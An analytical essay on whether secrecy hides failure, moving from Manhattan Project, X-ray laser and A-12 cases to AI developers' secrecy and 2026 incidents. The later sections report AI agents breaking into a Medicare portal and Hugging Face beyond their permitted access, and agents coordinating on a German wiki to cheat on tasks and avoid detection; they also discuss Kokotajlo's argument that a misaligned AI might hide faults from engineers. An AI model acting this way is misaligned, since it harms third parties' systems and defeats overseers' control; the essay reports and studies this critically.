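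Feynman is the main source for the conversations and the colonel's five minutes, and he was a gifted storyteller recalling events from about thirty years earlier. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper about an amplifier he designed, also says that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent a nuclear accident, but it is a secondary account.

Another of Feynman's stories needs more caution. He says that a group of young technicians running calculating machines at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months, and then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them what the numbers were for. But by his own account their previous supervisor had been neglecting them, and they also learned to run several problems at once. Telling them the purpose probably helped, but it can't account for all of the ninefold speedup. Hawkins and colleagues also list someone else as the group's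 leader in August 1945, so Feynman's role may have been less formal than he remembered.

Understanding the danger did not always prevent accidents. At Los Alamos, where the scientists knew the physics well, experiments with nearly critical amounts of material caused two serious accidents during the war period. One exposed four people to a large radiation dose, and the other killed a man. According to the official history, these experiments seemed so safe that they made people overconfident. In 1958, an accident with uranium solution at Oak Ridge irradiated eight workers, long after the hazard was common knowledge there.

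Even so, Oak Ridge is the clearest case of compartmentalisation itself creating a danger, without anyone covering anything up. The Army had separated the people who had the uranium from the people who knew what it could do, and neither group could see the problem until Segrè walked through the plant.

### The plutonium injections

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then its successor, the AEC, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to protect workers who handled it. Doctors could work out how much plutonium was in a worker's body from urine, but only if they knew what fraction a person excretes. According to Hawkins and colleagues, chemists had a working urine test by January 1945 but did not use it routinely until after "the first human tracer experiment" in April.

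The subject of that experiment was Ebb Cade, a Black construction worker who was in hospital at Oak Ridge after a car accident. Doctors gave him 4.7 micrograms of plutonium. By July, Los Alamos considered 1 microgram the safe limit for its own staff.

In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and other studies. Its 1995 report found that, with one possible exception, the patients probably did not know they were taking part in an experiment that would not benefit them. Plutonium was secret during the war, so the doctors could not have explained the injections fully, but they could still have asked for consent to an experiment. This excuse no longer applied after the Smyth Report made plutonium public in August 1945, and 15 of the 18 injections came after that.

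By 1947 the AEC was worried about what would happen if the public found out about the injections. An official reviewing a report on them for release warned that it could expose the experimenters and the government to a devastating lawsuit. On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC wrote that staff should withhold, and classify as secret, any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He did not cite any risk of a foreign country learning from the documents.

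Similar worries had affected record-keeping at Los Alamos. The official history says that the laboratory had too few health staff to keep complete records of radiation doses and blood counts, and that such records are valuable "chiefly as legal evidence in case of future claims against the project".

The AEC did show some concern for consent. In the same month as Haywood's memorandum, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for such research, including some prospect of benefit to the patient and written evidence that the patient had agreed. But the AEC did little to make these conditions known, so doctors could break them unknowingly and patients could not appeal to them.

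Secrecy harmed the patients further after the injections. They did not know they carried plutonium, so they could not seek medical advice about it or sue. When government-funded scientists began a follow-up study in 1973, they misled relatives about why they wanted to exhume some of the bodies. The AEC arranged for the surviving patients to be told only after an internal inquiry in 1974. The public paid little attention until 1993, when Eileen Welsome of *The Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the patients by name.

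Openness might not have prevented the experiments. The Advisory Committee found nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small tracer doses that were unlikely to cause harm, and researchers published many of them, including a Vanderbilt University study in which doctors gave radioactive iron to more than 800 pregnant women. In the Tuskegee study, which did not involve radiation, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades and reported the results in medical journals. The study ended only after a newspaper story in 1972.

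Readers of those journals had the facts, but most were doctors who accepted the customs of their profession. Openness therefore protects people only if somebody who would object learns what is happening. Haywood's memorandum was meant to keep such people uninformed, since it singled out the documents most likely to produce an objection.

### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tried to build a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The bomb would explode in space, surrounded by thin metal rods. Its radiation would make each rod emit a narrow beam of X-rays just before it vaporised, and the beams would destroy enemy missiles. The laser was one of the more ambitious ideas behind President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, and its main champion was Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory.

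In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that the work was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's nuclear weapons programme, thought this was badly wrong because the scientists had not yet established the basic physics. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it. A year later Teller told two other senior officials, Paul Nitze and Robert McFarlane, that a single device the size of an executive's desk might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another letter, and Batzel stopped that one too. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985.

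The evidence came from underground nuclear tests, in which instruments had to record the beam before the explosion destroyed them. Some of the instruments used beryllium mirrors. Physicists at Livermore and at Los Alamos, its rival laboratory, realised that oxygen contaminating the mirrors could glow when radiation hit it, and that the detectors might be counting this glow as laser light, which could make the beam look much brighter than it was. Later tests with different instruments gave less encouraging results.

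The scientists who found this problem had clearances, so the secret system corrected a technical error. Los Alamos was a good critic because it had its own experts and no stake in Livermore's success. But university physicists who specialised in lasers could not examine the data or the mirrors. There were many more of them, and they might have spotted the problem sooner. Most of the public first heard about it in late 1985, through leaks to reporters.

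The American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, assembled a panel to carry out a broader check. Its members received clearances and classified briefings on beam weapons. They concluded that scientists still had to validate many of the physical concepts behind the X-ray laser before anyone could judge its use in missile defence. The panel finished its report in 1986, but the government took about seven months to clear it for publication.

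Batzel used a director's ordinary authority to stop Woodruff from sending his letters. Classification did not prevent Woodruff from sending them, since both men and the officials he wanted to reach were allowed to discuss the programme. But it made Batzel's decision harder to get around. A scientist overruled by his director on an open university project could have published his objections or shown the measurements to colleagues elsewhere, but Woodruff could not lawfully do either.

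Teller himself had recently argued against this kind of secrecy. In *The Secrecy Charade*, an essay published in Reason in about 1982, he proposed that nearly all secrets expire after a year, with the president personally approving rare exceptions. He wrote that secrecy "encourages ignorance" and complained that it prevented a general explanation of new defensive weapons. If the government had adopted his rule and made no exception for the X-ray laser, outside physicists could have studied the first test, from 1980, well before he wrote to Keyworth.

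Woodruff's letters became public in 1987, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the dispute in 1988. The GAO was milder than Woodruff's supporters had hoped, treating Teller's letters as part of a range of mostly optimistic statements from the laboratory rather than as a clear case of deception. The test data were still classified, so readers of the public report could not judge who had been right about the physics. The work ended in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

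This outcome fits a warning in Quist's handbook on classification. Like Kantrowitz, he expects the most ambitious secret projects to suffer most, and he quotes the view that they are very likely to go wrong when they rush to apply what they find. He adds that workers in a closed field may gradually lower their standards if the best people outside it never review their work. But Quist offers these points as expert opinion and does not count how often secret projects fail.

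### The Navy's A-12

The Navy ran the A-12, a planned carrier-based stealth attack aircraft, as a special access programme. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it for no more than about $4.8 billion. The design soon grew too heavy, partly because the companies struggled to make large composite parts.

After a review of major aircraft programmes, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress on 26 April 1990 that the A-12 was broadly on course. On 1 June the companies building it told the Navy that the first flight would be late, the cost would exceed the limit, and they could not afford the loss. Cheney cancelled the aircraft on 7 January 1991.

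The trouble had been visible in the accounts. Cost analysts can forecast a contract's final cost by comparing what the completed work should have cost with what it did cost:

forecast = total budget × (actual cost of work done ÷ budgeted cost of work done)

As an invented example, suppose a contract has a budget of $4 billion, and work budgeted at $1 billion has cost $1.25 billion. If the remaining work overruns at the same rate, the final cost will be $5 billion. Pentagon analysts had found from hundreds of earlier contracts that those already well over budget hardly ever recover, though managers can always argue that the remaining work will go better.

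Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, investigated at the Navy's request and reported in November 1990 that Navy and Pentagon analysts had forecast large overruns before Cheney spoke to Congress. The programme manager had preferred the most optimistic forecasts, and the more pessimistic ones did not reach Cheney. Beach treated the special access rules as an aggravating factor at most. They reduced the number of people who could ask questions, but the analysts who forecast the overruns and the officials who failed to pass on their forecasts all had access. He mainly blamed pressure on managers to be optimistic, an "abiding cultural problem" that he did not think was unique to the Navy.

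A better argument that secrecy damaged the A-12 is about engineering. The companies claimed that the government already knew from other secret stealth aircraft how difficult the work would be, but had not told them. If so, compartmentalisation led the companies to promise an aircraft they could not build for the price.

The companies made this claim in a lawsuit over who should pay. The courts stopped examining it because the evidence could have revealed military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that, since no court could safely test the companies' defence, neither side could recover its money from the other in court. The government had wanted about $1.35 billion back. In 2014 the companies settled by agreeing to provide aircraft and other credits worth $400 million. Because secrecy had prevented the inquiry, nobody had established in public, 23 years after the cancellation, whether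 secrecy had helped to cause the failure.

### Secret programmes that worked

Other secret programmes produced results quickly. The U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it, and cost less than its budget. The Air Force had turned down Lockheed's design, but a panel of outside scientists, including Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, persuaded the CIA and Eisenhower to take it up. Although the programme was secret, it began because outsiders with clearances and access to the president had questioned the Air Force's decision.

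The first twelve launches of the Corona satellites, whose photographs later helped to disprove the missile gap, brought nothing back. The thirteenth returned a capsule without film, and the fourteenth returned photographs in August 1960. The managers could not convince themselves that the early missions had gone well, because none had produced pictures. They also had little chance of hiding the failures, because the government had announced the launches under a cover story about scientific research.

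The F-117 stealth aircraft was a still larger advance. In 1976 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had Lockheed and Northrop build competing full-size models. Engineers mounted them on a pole at an Air Force range to measure how strongly they reflected radar, and Lockheed won. Lockheed's two prototypes both crashed, but only after providing the data the engineers needed. The F-117 first flew in 1981, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1988. The design relied partly on open science, since a Lockheed engineer had used a method for calculating reflections that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in 1962.

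Lockheed's secret design office was 38 years old when the F-117 flew, which is awkward for Kantrowitz's claim that secret institutions decay.

All three programmes had small teams, experienced leaders and customers who badly wanted the product. Just as importantly, each faced early tests whose results were hard to dispute, such as whether an aircraft could reach 70,000 feet. The X-ray laser's tests, by contrast, needed a lot of interpretation by people who hoped it would work. The A-12 never flew, so its managers could keep arguing about forecasts.

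Physical tests did not catch every kind of mistake. CIA officials had expected Soviet radar to have difficulty tracking the U-2, but it tracked the aircraft from the first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956. They had also assured Eisenhower that a pilot was unlikely to survive being shot down. In May 1960 the United States therefore claimed that a lost U-2 had been studying the weather, and Nikita Khrushchev then announced that the pilot was alive and in custody. Engineers had tested the aircraft thoroughly, but only a few officials could have questioned the cover story prepared for its loss.

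Secrecy also caused problems for the F-117 programme. For several years, its pilots flew only at night to keep the aircraft hidden, which left many of them tired. Two died in crashes in 1986 and 1987, and fatigue may have contributed.

### Which programmes become known

These cases can't show how often secret programmes fail, because they are not a fair sample. Journalists and congressional committees look for scandals. Lawsuits revealed much of what is known about the A-12, and a personnel dispute helped make the story of the X-ray laser public. Agencies also like to publicise their successes. The government declassified Corona in 1995, and the CIA has published a detailed history of the U-2. A secret project that quietly wasted money for five years and then closed may never become known as either a scandal or a success.

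The bias can go in either direction. Suppose that there have been 100 secret programmes, of which 30 failed. The public hears about only some of them:

| What becomes public | Known failures | Known successes | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of failures, 20% of successes | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| 20% of failures, 60% of successes | 6 | 42 | 13% |

The true rate is 30% in both rows. An observer who knows only the published cases cannot tell which row is closer to the truth.

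Failures of open programmes are easier to count than those of secret ones, and there are many. The Army cancelled its Comanche helicopter in 2004 after spending about $7 billion. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled most of Future Combat Systems, a plan for a family of networked Army vehicles, after spending more than twice as much. Auditors had publicly criticised that programme for years. Outside criticism therefore doesn't guarantee that a government will stop a bad programme early, even when the critics have the figures.

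### What a fair comparison would need

No published study seems to have compared a representative set of secret programmes with similar open ones. The GAO's regular assessments of major weapon programmes leave out most classified work. In 1996 RAND examined whether other programmes could copy the F-117's methods, but one success isn't enough to distinguish the effect of secrecy from the effects of a small staff and an experienced contractor. Quist quotes a manager at a nuclear weapons laboratory who thought unclassified research made far more progress than classified research. The manager was well placed to see both, but unclassified research may also attract different people and involve easier problems.

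Auditors with clearances could make a better comparison by starting from a complete list of programmes the government had approved, including those it later abandoned, and deciding in advance what counted as failure. They would need to match each secret programme with an open one of similar size, age, contract type and technical ambition. Matching on technical ambition matters most, because governments tend to hide their boldest projects, which would fail more often even without secrecy.

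The size of the study depends on how much secrecy raises the failure rate. If 20% of open programmes fail and 50% of secret ones do, the auditors would need about 36 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If only 30% of secret programmes fail, they would need about 290 of each, and there may not be that many large secret programmes.

The auditors could learn more from each programme by measuring delay instead of counting failures. They would record when someone inside first documented a serious problem and when an official with the power to act learned of it. For the A-12, the first date would come from the analysts' forecasts. If the gap was usually longer in secret programmes than in open ones with similar problems and incentives for managers, that would be good evidence that secrecy protects failure. If the gaps were about the same, Beach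 was probably right to mainly blame the pressure to be optimistic.

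## What AI developers keep secret, and what has followed

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Several dates from these incidents later became public, so outsiders can sometimes work out how long a developer took to notice a problem and how long it then waited to tell anyone. In 2025, a former OpenAI researcher had warned that AI companies might keep something much bigger secret.

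### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. In the group's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argued that secrecy would make developers more likely to lose control of AGI and a few people more likely to gain too much power from it.

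He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030, and that by default it will hide the fact for some months. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the newest system could do. He guessed that companies were already taking about three to nine months to announce a new capability. He expected the gap to grow, because leaders would want to use the system to speed up their own research before anyone could interfere. They would worry about competitors and a public backlash, and perhaps about a government shutting them down.

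Such a secret might be harder to keep than he expects, because a developer needs enormous data centres, which are visible from the air, and investors, who like to hear about progress. But satellite photographs don't show whether the chips are serving customers or doing research, and developers can brief investors in private. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know about it, and managers can monitor everything the systems write. People might also dismiss an employee's warning as hype.

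Kokotajlo next assumes that very few people would judge whether the system was safe. A few dozen staff would study it, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. He expects this group to include the president, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who was already involved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would probably lack the expertise to judge the company's safety case, its argument that the system is safe enough, and every outside expert he consulted would be another possible leak.

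This matters because, in Kokotajlo's view, an AI system with the wrong goals might try to hide that fault from its engineers, who can find and fix some other faults without the system resisting. If the system is more capable than its developers and has access to their computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. He compares this with SpaceX, whose rockets explode even though its engineers understand the physics well. The company fixes the problem and launches again, but an AGI developer might not get a second attempt.

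He concludes that the most likely result is a dangerous system that its developers believe is safe. His numbers for this don't help much, because they add up to 95% and include two categories he never defines. The argument for more reviewers is stronger. If each reviewer independently had a 2% chance of spotting a particular fault, 30 reviewers together would have a 45% chance of catching it, and 300 would have a more than 99% chance. The gain would be smaller if the extra reviewers ran the same tests as the first 30, and would disappear if the system hid the fault from everyone.

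Kokotajlo's last premise doesn't depend on the system being dangerous. If it did what it was told, the few people who controlled it could use it to take over the government. They might also be tempted by lesser abuses. For example, leaders who feared a trial over their earlier recklessness could ask the system how to avoid one.

### What he would open, and the objection about competitors

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was a bad idea. He expected it to start an intense race that somebody who cut corners would win, and he thought the best protection was for good people to build it first. By 2025 he believed the race was happening anyway and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about the work whether or not the American public did, just as Stalin had known more about the Manhattan Project than Congress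 did.

He would still keep model weights away from terrorists. But he wants companies to publish their best internal test scores once their models pass an agreed level, along with a safety case that the public can comment on. He also wants employees to be free to criticise the safety case online without permission. He would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models that a company is using only internally. This approach is selective secrecy, though it would open up far more than most developers do. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in any of these policies.

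The comparison with Stalin is less useful for competition between American companies. They presumably don't spy on one another as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they would learn more from what a rival published. A high test score shows that some approach works, which helps competitors choose what to research and persuade investors to fund it. Access to the model itself could help them more, because they could train their own models on its output, as OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of doing.

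If every developer had to disclose the same things, each company would lose less than it would by going first. Disclosure might also make secret methods less valuable and so reduce investment in them, although it could equally speed up the whole field. How a leading company would use its lead matters most. Shrinking that lead would do serious harm if the company would have spent the extra months making its system safer, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but little harm if it would have simply pressed on. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in August 2026 to add safeguards, so a leading company will sometimes slow down. But it did this after a public embarrassment, which is not the situation that defenders of a private lead envisage.

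Outside access also carries a risk of misuse. Safety researchers often want a model without its usual refusals, and someone monitoring their requests may find it hard to tell a test from an attack. Limiting each researcher's use of the model and having people read a sample of the transcripts would reduce the risk. Publishing a safety case or a table of scores is much less dangerous than giving outsiders access, so a government could require publication and still reject access for ten thousand testers.

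### Testing the three-to-nine-month guess

Kokotajlo's guess fits at least one older model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI announced it about seven months later, in March 2023.

The best-documented case from 2026 is less clear. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quotes OpenAI as saying that one of the models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July was an "even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 54 days after that attack began, but Engadget does not say that Astra was the model involved. If it was, OpenAI had the capability at least 54 days before launch. The gap would reach three months only if the model had its abilities by 3 June.

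Kokotajlo was also talking about announcements, which can come before a launch. OpenAI had mentioned the unnamed model in July, and Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Measured to an announcement, the gap may have been shorter than three months. Nothing about Astra supports his prediction that gaps would get longer.

Developers never announce some models. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model that entered an Australian government health portal in June was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The public learned about the model three months later because of the breach. A proper test of Kokotajlo's guess would need the date each model first reached a given score inside the company, and developers seldom publish those dates.

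### What the companies withhold

Anyone can examine a released model to some extent by using it. Outsiders cannot do this with a model deployed only internally, which may also have fewer safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that the model in the Australian case lacked some of the safeguards used in its public products. The model was supposed to answer research questions from published statistics. An unannounced model with weaker safeguards was therefore acting on other people's computers, and their owners had no reason to look out for it.

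Companies also hold back much of what they know about released models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scorecard, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. They fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest (Stanford University, 2025).

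The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers revised their questions in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which the addition of new companies can't explain. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Their customers may be able to insist on answers, or these companies may have less to hide.

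The index is a weak measure of the secrecy that worries Kokotajlo. It scores what companies publish about their flagship models, so a company could score well while saying nothing about a more capable model it uses internally. Much of what low-scoring companies hide, such as the sources of their training data, probably has more to do with competitors and copyright lawsuits than with safety.

Research results have also become harder to get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and was holding back some "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Such a delay protects a commercial lead but still lets other scientists check the work eventually. In December 2025 Wired reported a more worrying complaint at OpenAI, where at least two economic researchers had left amid concern that the company was reluctant to publish unwelcome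 findings about AI's effects on the economy. OpenAI disputed this. If the complaint is right, the company was holding back results because they were embarrassing, even though nobody could have used them to build a dangerous model.

OpenAI also keeps some projects secret from its own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times described a policy called information tenting, under which only employees inside a project's "tent" may know about the project. Staff working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing the model in shared office space. OpenAI had tightened its security after it came to suspect DeepSeek of copying its models. It also added fingerprint checks and kept some systems offline.

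This is compartmentalisation, and the reason for it is much the same as General Groves's. It could also recreate the danger at Oak Ridge, where the people handling uranium did not know what it could do. A safety researcher outside the tent can't recognise a fault in a model she hasn't heard of. There is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI. A tent that includes the right safety staff would avoid the problem, but they would have little influence if they joined after the main decisions.

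### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the clause that allowed it to. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

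The secrecy about the agreement may have done more harm than the agreement itself. People who heard no complaints from former OpenAI staff might have been reassured, not knowing that some had promised not to complain.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of advanced AI. Eleven of the 13 signers were from OpenAI. They wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and to outsiders, and let staff speak publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Existing whistleblower protections mostly did not cover the signers' concerns, because much of what worried them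 was legal.

These complaints came from people who wanted more openness, but employees who wanted more security also fell out with OpenAI. *Open AI hackat*, SweClockers' summary of a New York Times report, says that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because the forum held no customer data. Aschenbrenner criticised OpenAI's security and later lost his job over an alleged leak, though the company denied that the two were connected. Because the board knew about the breach, this case is less serious than one where the board is also uninformed.

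Some staff have spoken openly in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about a world in peril and the difficulty of acting on one's values at work. The letter described no particular decision, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had made a mistake. In September Kai Chen, OpenAI's new head of alignment research, told Wired that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Evidently a senior employee can criticise the whole industry's pace and keep his job.

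People with specific complaints about a company's conduct have been more cautious. In the clearest example, four people speaking anonymously told Reuters that OpenAI staff who wanted a wider investigation into its agents' takeover of a German website had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation.

### The intrusions of 2026

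On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending got past the controls on a government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public announcement on 24 September.

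OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

The German case began in late May, when agents started using a dormant wiki for programmers as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters story, says that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and had not disclosed it. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August and published their findings on 4 September.

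Other developers have had similar accidents. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests going back to April. The Indian Express says that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, but gives no dates. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, says that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. It names no source and calls the incident the first of its kind, which conflicts with Anthropic's April date. The Google entry below is therefore the least reliable. Dashes mark dates missing from these reports.

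| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer knew | Victim was told | Public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, by the government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Found the attack itself by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role later that month |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From late May | Weeks before 4 September | — | 4 September, by outside researchers |
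| Security tests (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Tests (Meta) | — | — | — | Months afterwards, by Meta |
| Security test (Google) | May | — | — | By late September |

### Noticing late and telling late

A developer that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't be concealing it, so the wait before a victim hears has two parts:

total delay = (date developer knew − date of event) + (date victim was told − date developer knew)

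OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare portal breach and another 29 to report it by email, or 83 in total. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives the usual figure of 84, which counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Better monitoring would have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice, which was nearly two-thirds of the delay, whatever the company's attitude to secrecy. OpenAI's slowness over Hugging Face was also a failure to notice.

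The other 29 days are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". That is a sensible reason to wait a few days, but the notice was still inaccurate after a month of checking. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while the company's later public account says the model did retrieve some. Officials repeated the error in a briefing for the responsible minister that described the breach as low impact.

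Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have notified the victims much sooner, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI could have said nothing, so the delay looks more like poor handling than an attempt to hide the breach.

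The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia took about 36 hours to read the email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Some of this silence was reasonable, because the agency had to confirm the weakness and did not take the portal offline until 15 September. But the silence in the final two weeks before the public learned of the breach was partly the government's choice.

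The German wiki is the better example of deliberate silence. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A security researcher who reviewed the findings thought the agents had also tried to hack the site, which OpenAI disputed. Even on OpenAI's account, other developers and website owners had reason to know that agents were coordinating on the open internet to get round the company's restrictions. The researchers had only what the agents wrote on the wiki. They pointed out that the agents' recorded reasoning, which OpenAI holds, would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives.

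OpenAI changed its position the day after the story came out. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that the company acknowledged the activity and said its disclosure practices needed to expand. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of other misbehaviour. One incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

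Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no deadline, though Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Publishing too early could expose a victim that hasn't fixed its systems, but the rule sets no deadline for the incidents that matter most to other people.

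OpenAI deserves credit for searching for incidents involving its agents. It has informed more than 100 organisations about such incidents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A company that searches harder will find more incidents, so a longer list doesn't prove that its models behave worse. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving the Australian government. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched. If governments and the press punish only the companies that disclose incidents, other companies will learn not to search for them.

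### Records that would show whether secrecy mattered

None of these dates proves that secrecy changed a safety decision. OpenAI might have trained and released the same models even if every incident had been made public the day it happened.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that on 28 August it restarted its largest planned training run, which it had paused while it strengthened its controls. When it launched Astra on 3 September, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least 22 days, but it did not notify the Australian government until a week after the launch. The papers for both decisions would show whether the people who approved them had been told about the Medicare and wiki incidents, whether anyone objected, and what conditions they set. If the approvers knew and had already tightened the relevant controls, not telling the public probably made little difference to safety.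 If the papers left out the incidents, the problem was inside the company, and some of the decision-makers might have found out from a press release.

A dated list of changes to OpenAI's safeguards would help show whether the company acted because it learned of a problem or because the problem became public. If it restricted its agents' internet access soon after 12 August, it was reacting to the breach itself. If it waited until after 4 September or 24 September, public pressure is a better explanation. The changes it has described so far provide mixed evidence. It paused training after the Hugging Face attack was public, when it had both reasons to act, and it published its disclosure framework 12 days after the wiki story.

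Internal messages about the wiki could show whether Reuters' sources or OpenAI's spokesperson gave the more accurate account. Investigators would want to know who asked for a wider inquiry, who refused and why, although the company could claim that its lawyers' advice is confidential. Future disputes may be better documented. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos* (2026), disagreements under the new framework can go to OpenAI's safety advisory group and then to its management. For cases with no deadline, it would be useful to record when each one entered the slow track and why it stayed there.

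For tented projects, access logs would show when each safety researcher joined and which decisions had already been made. If safety staff joined before the main training run in five of ten projects and after it in the other five, investigators could compare how often their advice changed the plan in each group. The two groups would need to be similar in other ways, because managers might bring safety staff in early on the projects that worried them most.

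The most direct test would be to repeat a decision with different people. The company would give outside experts only the evidence its managers had on a particular day and ask whether they would have started the training run. If most of them agreed with the managers, secrecy had done little harm in that case. If most would have waited, the next question would be whether they noticed a risk the managers had missed or just had less to lose from a delay.

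## Can oversight work when a programme must stay secret?

Internal records help outsiders only if someone outside the programme is allowed to read them. Governments usually show the secrets to a few legislators, advisers or inspectors who promise to keep them, and in 2026 some AI developers began to do much the same. Whether such an arrangement works depends on whether the overseers are independent of the programme, what they may see, whether they may speak about it, and whether they can stop anything.

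### Congress and the bomb

In 1943 Senator Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in defence spending. According to OSTI, in June the committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was about to build its plutonium plant. Groves had Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ask Truman not to investigate the site. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it. When Stimson told him by telephone that the plant was part of a secret development, Truman replied that Stimson need not say another word.

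Truman's committee was independent and could publish what it found, but it could do little about a plant it had agreed not to investigate. Truman had good reason to trust Stimson, who had served presidents of both parties, but Stimson was also one of the people in charge of the programme.

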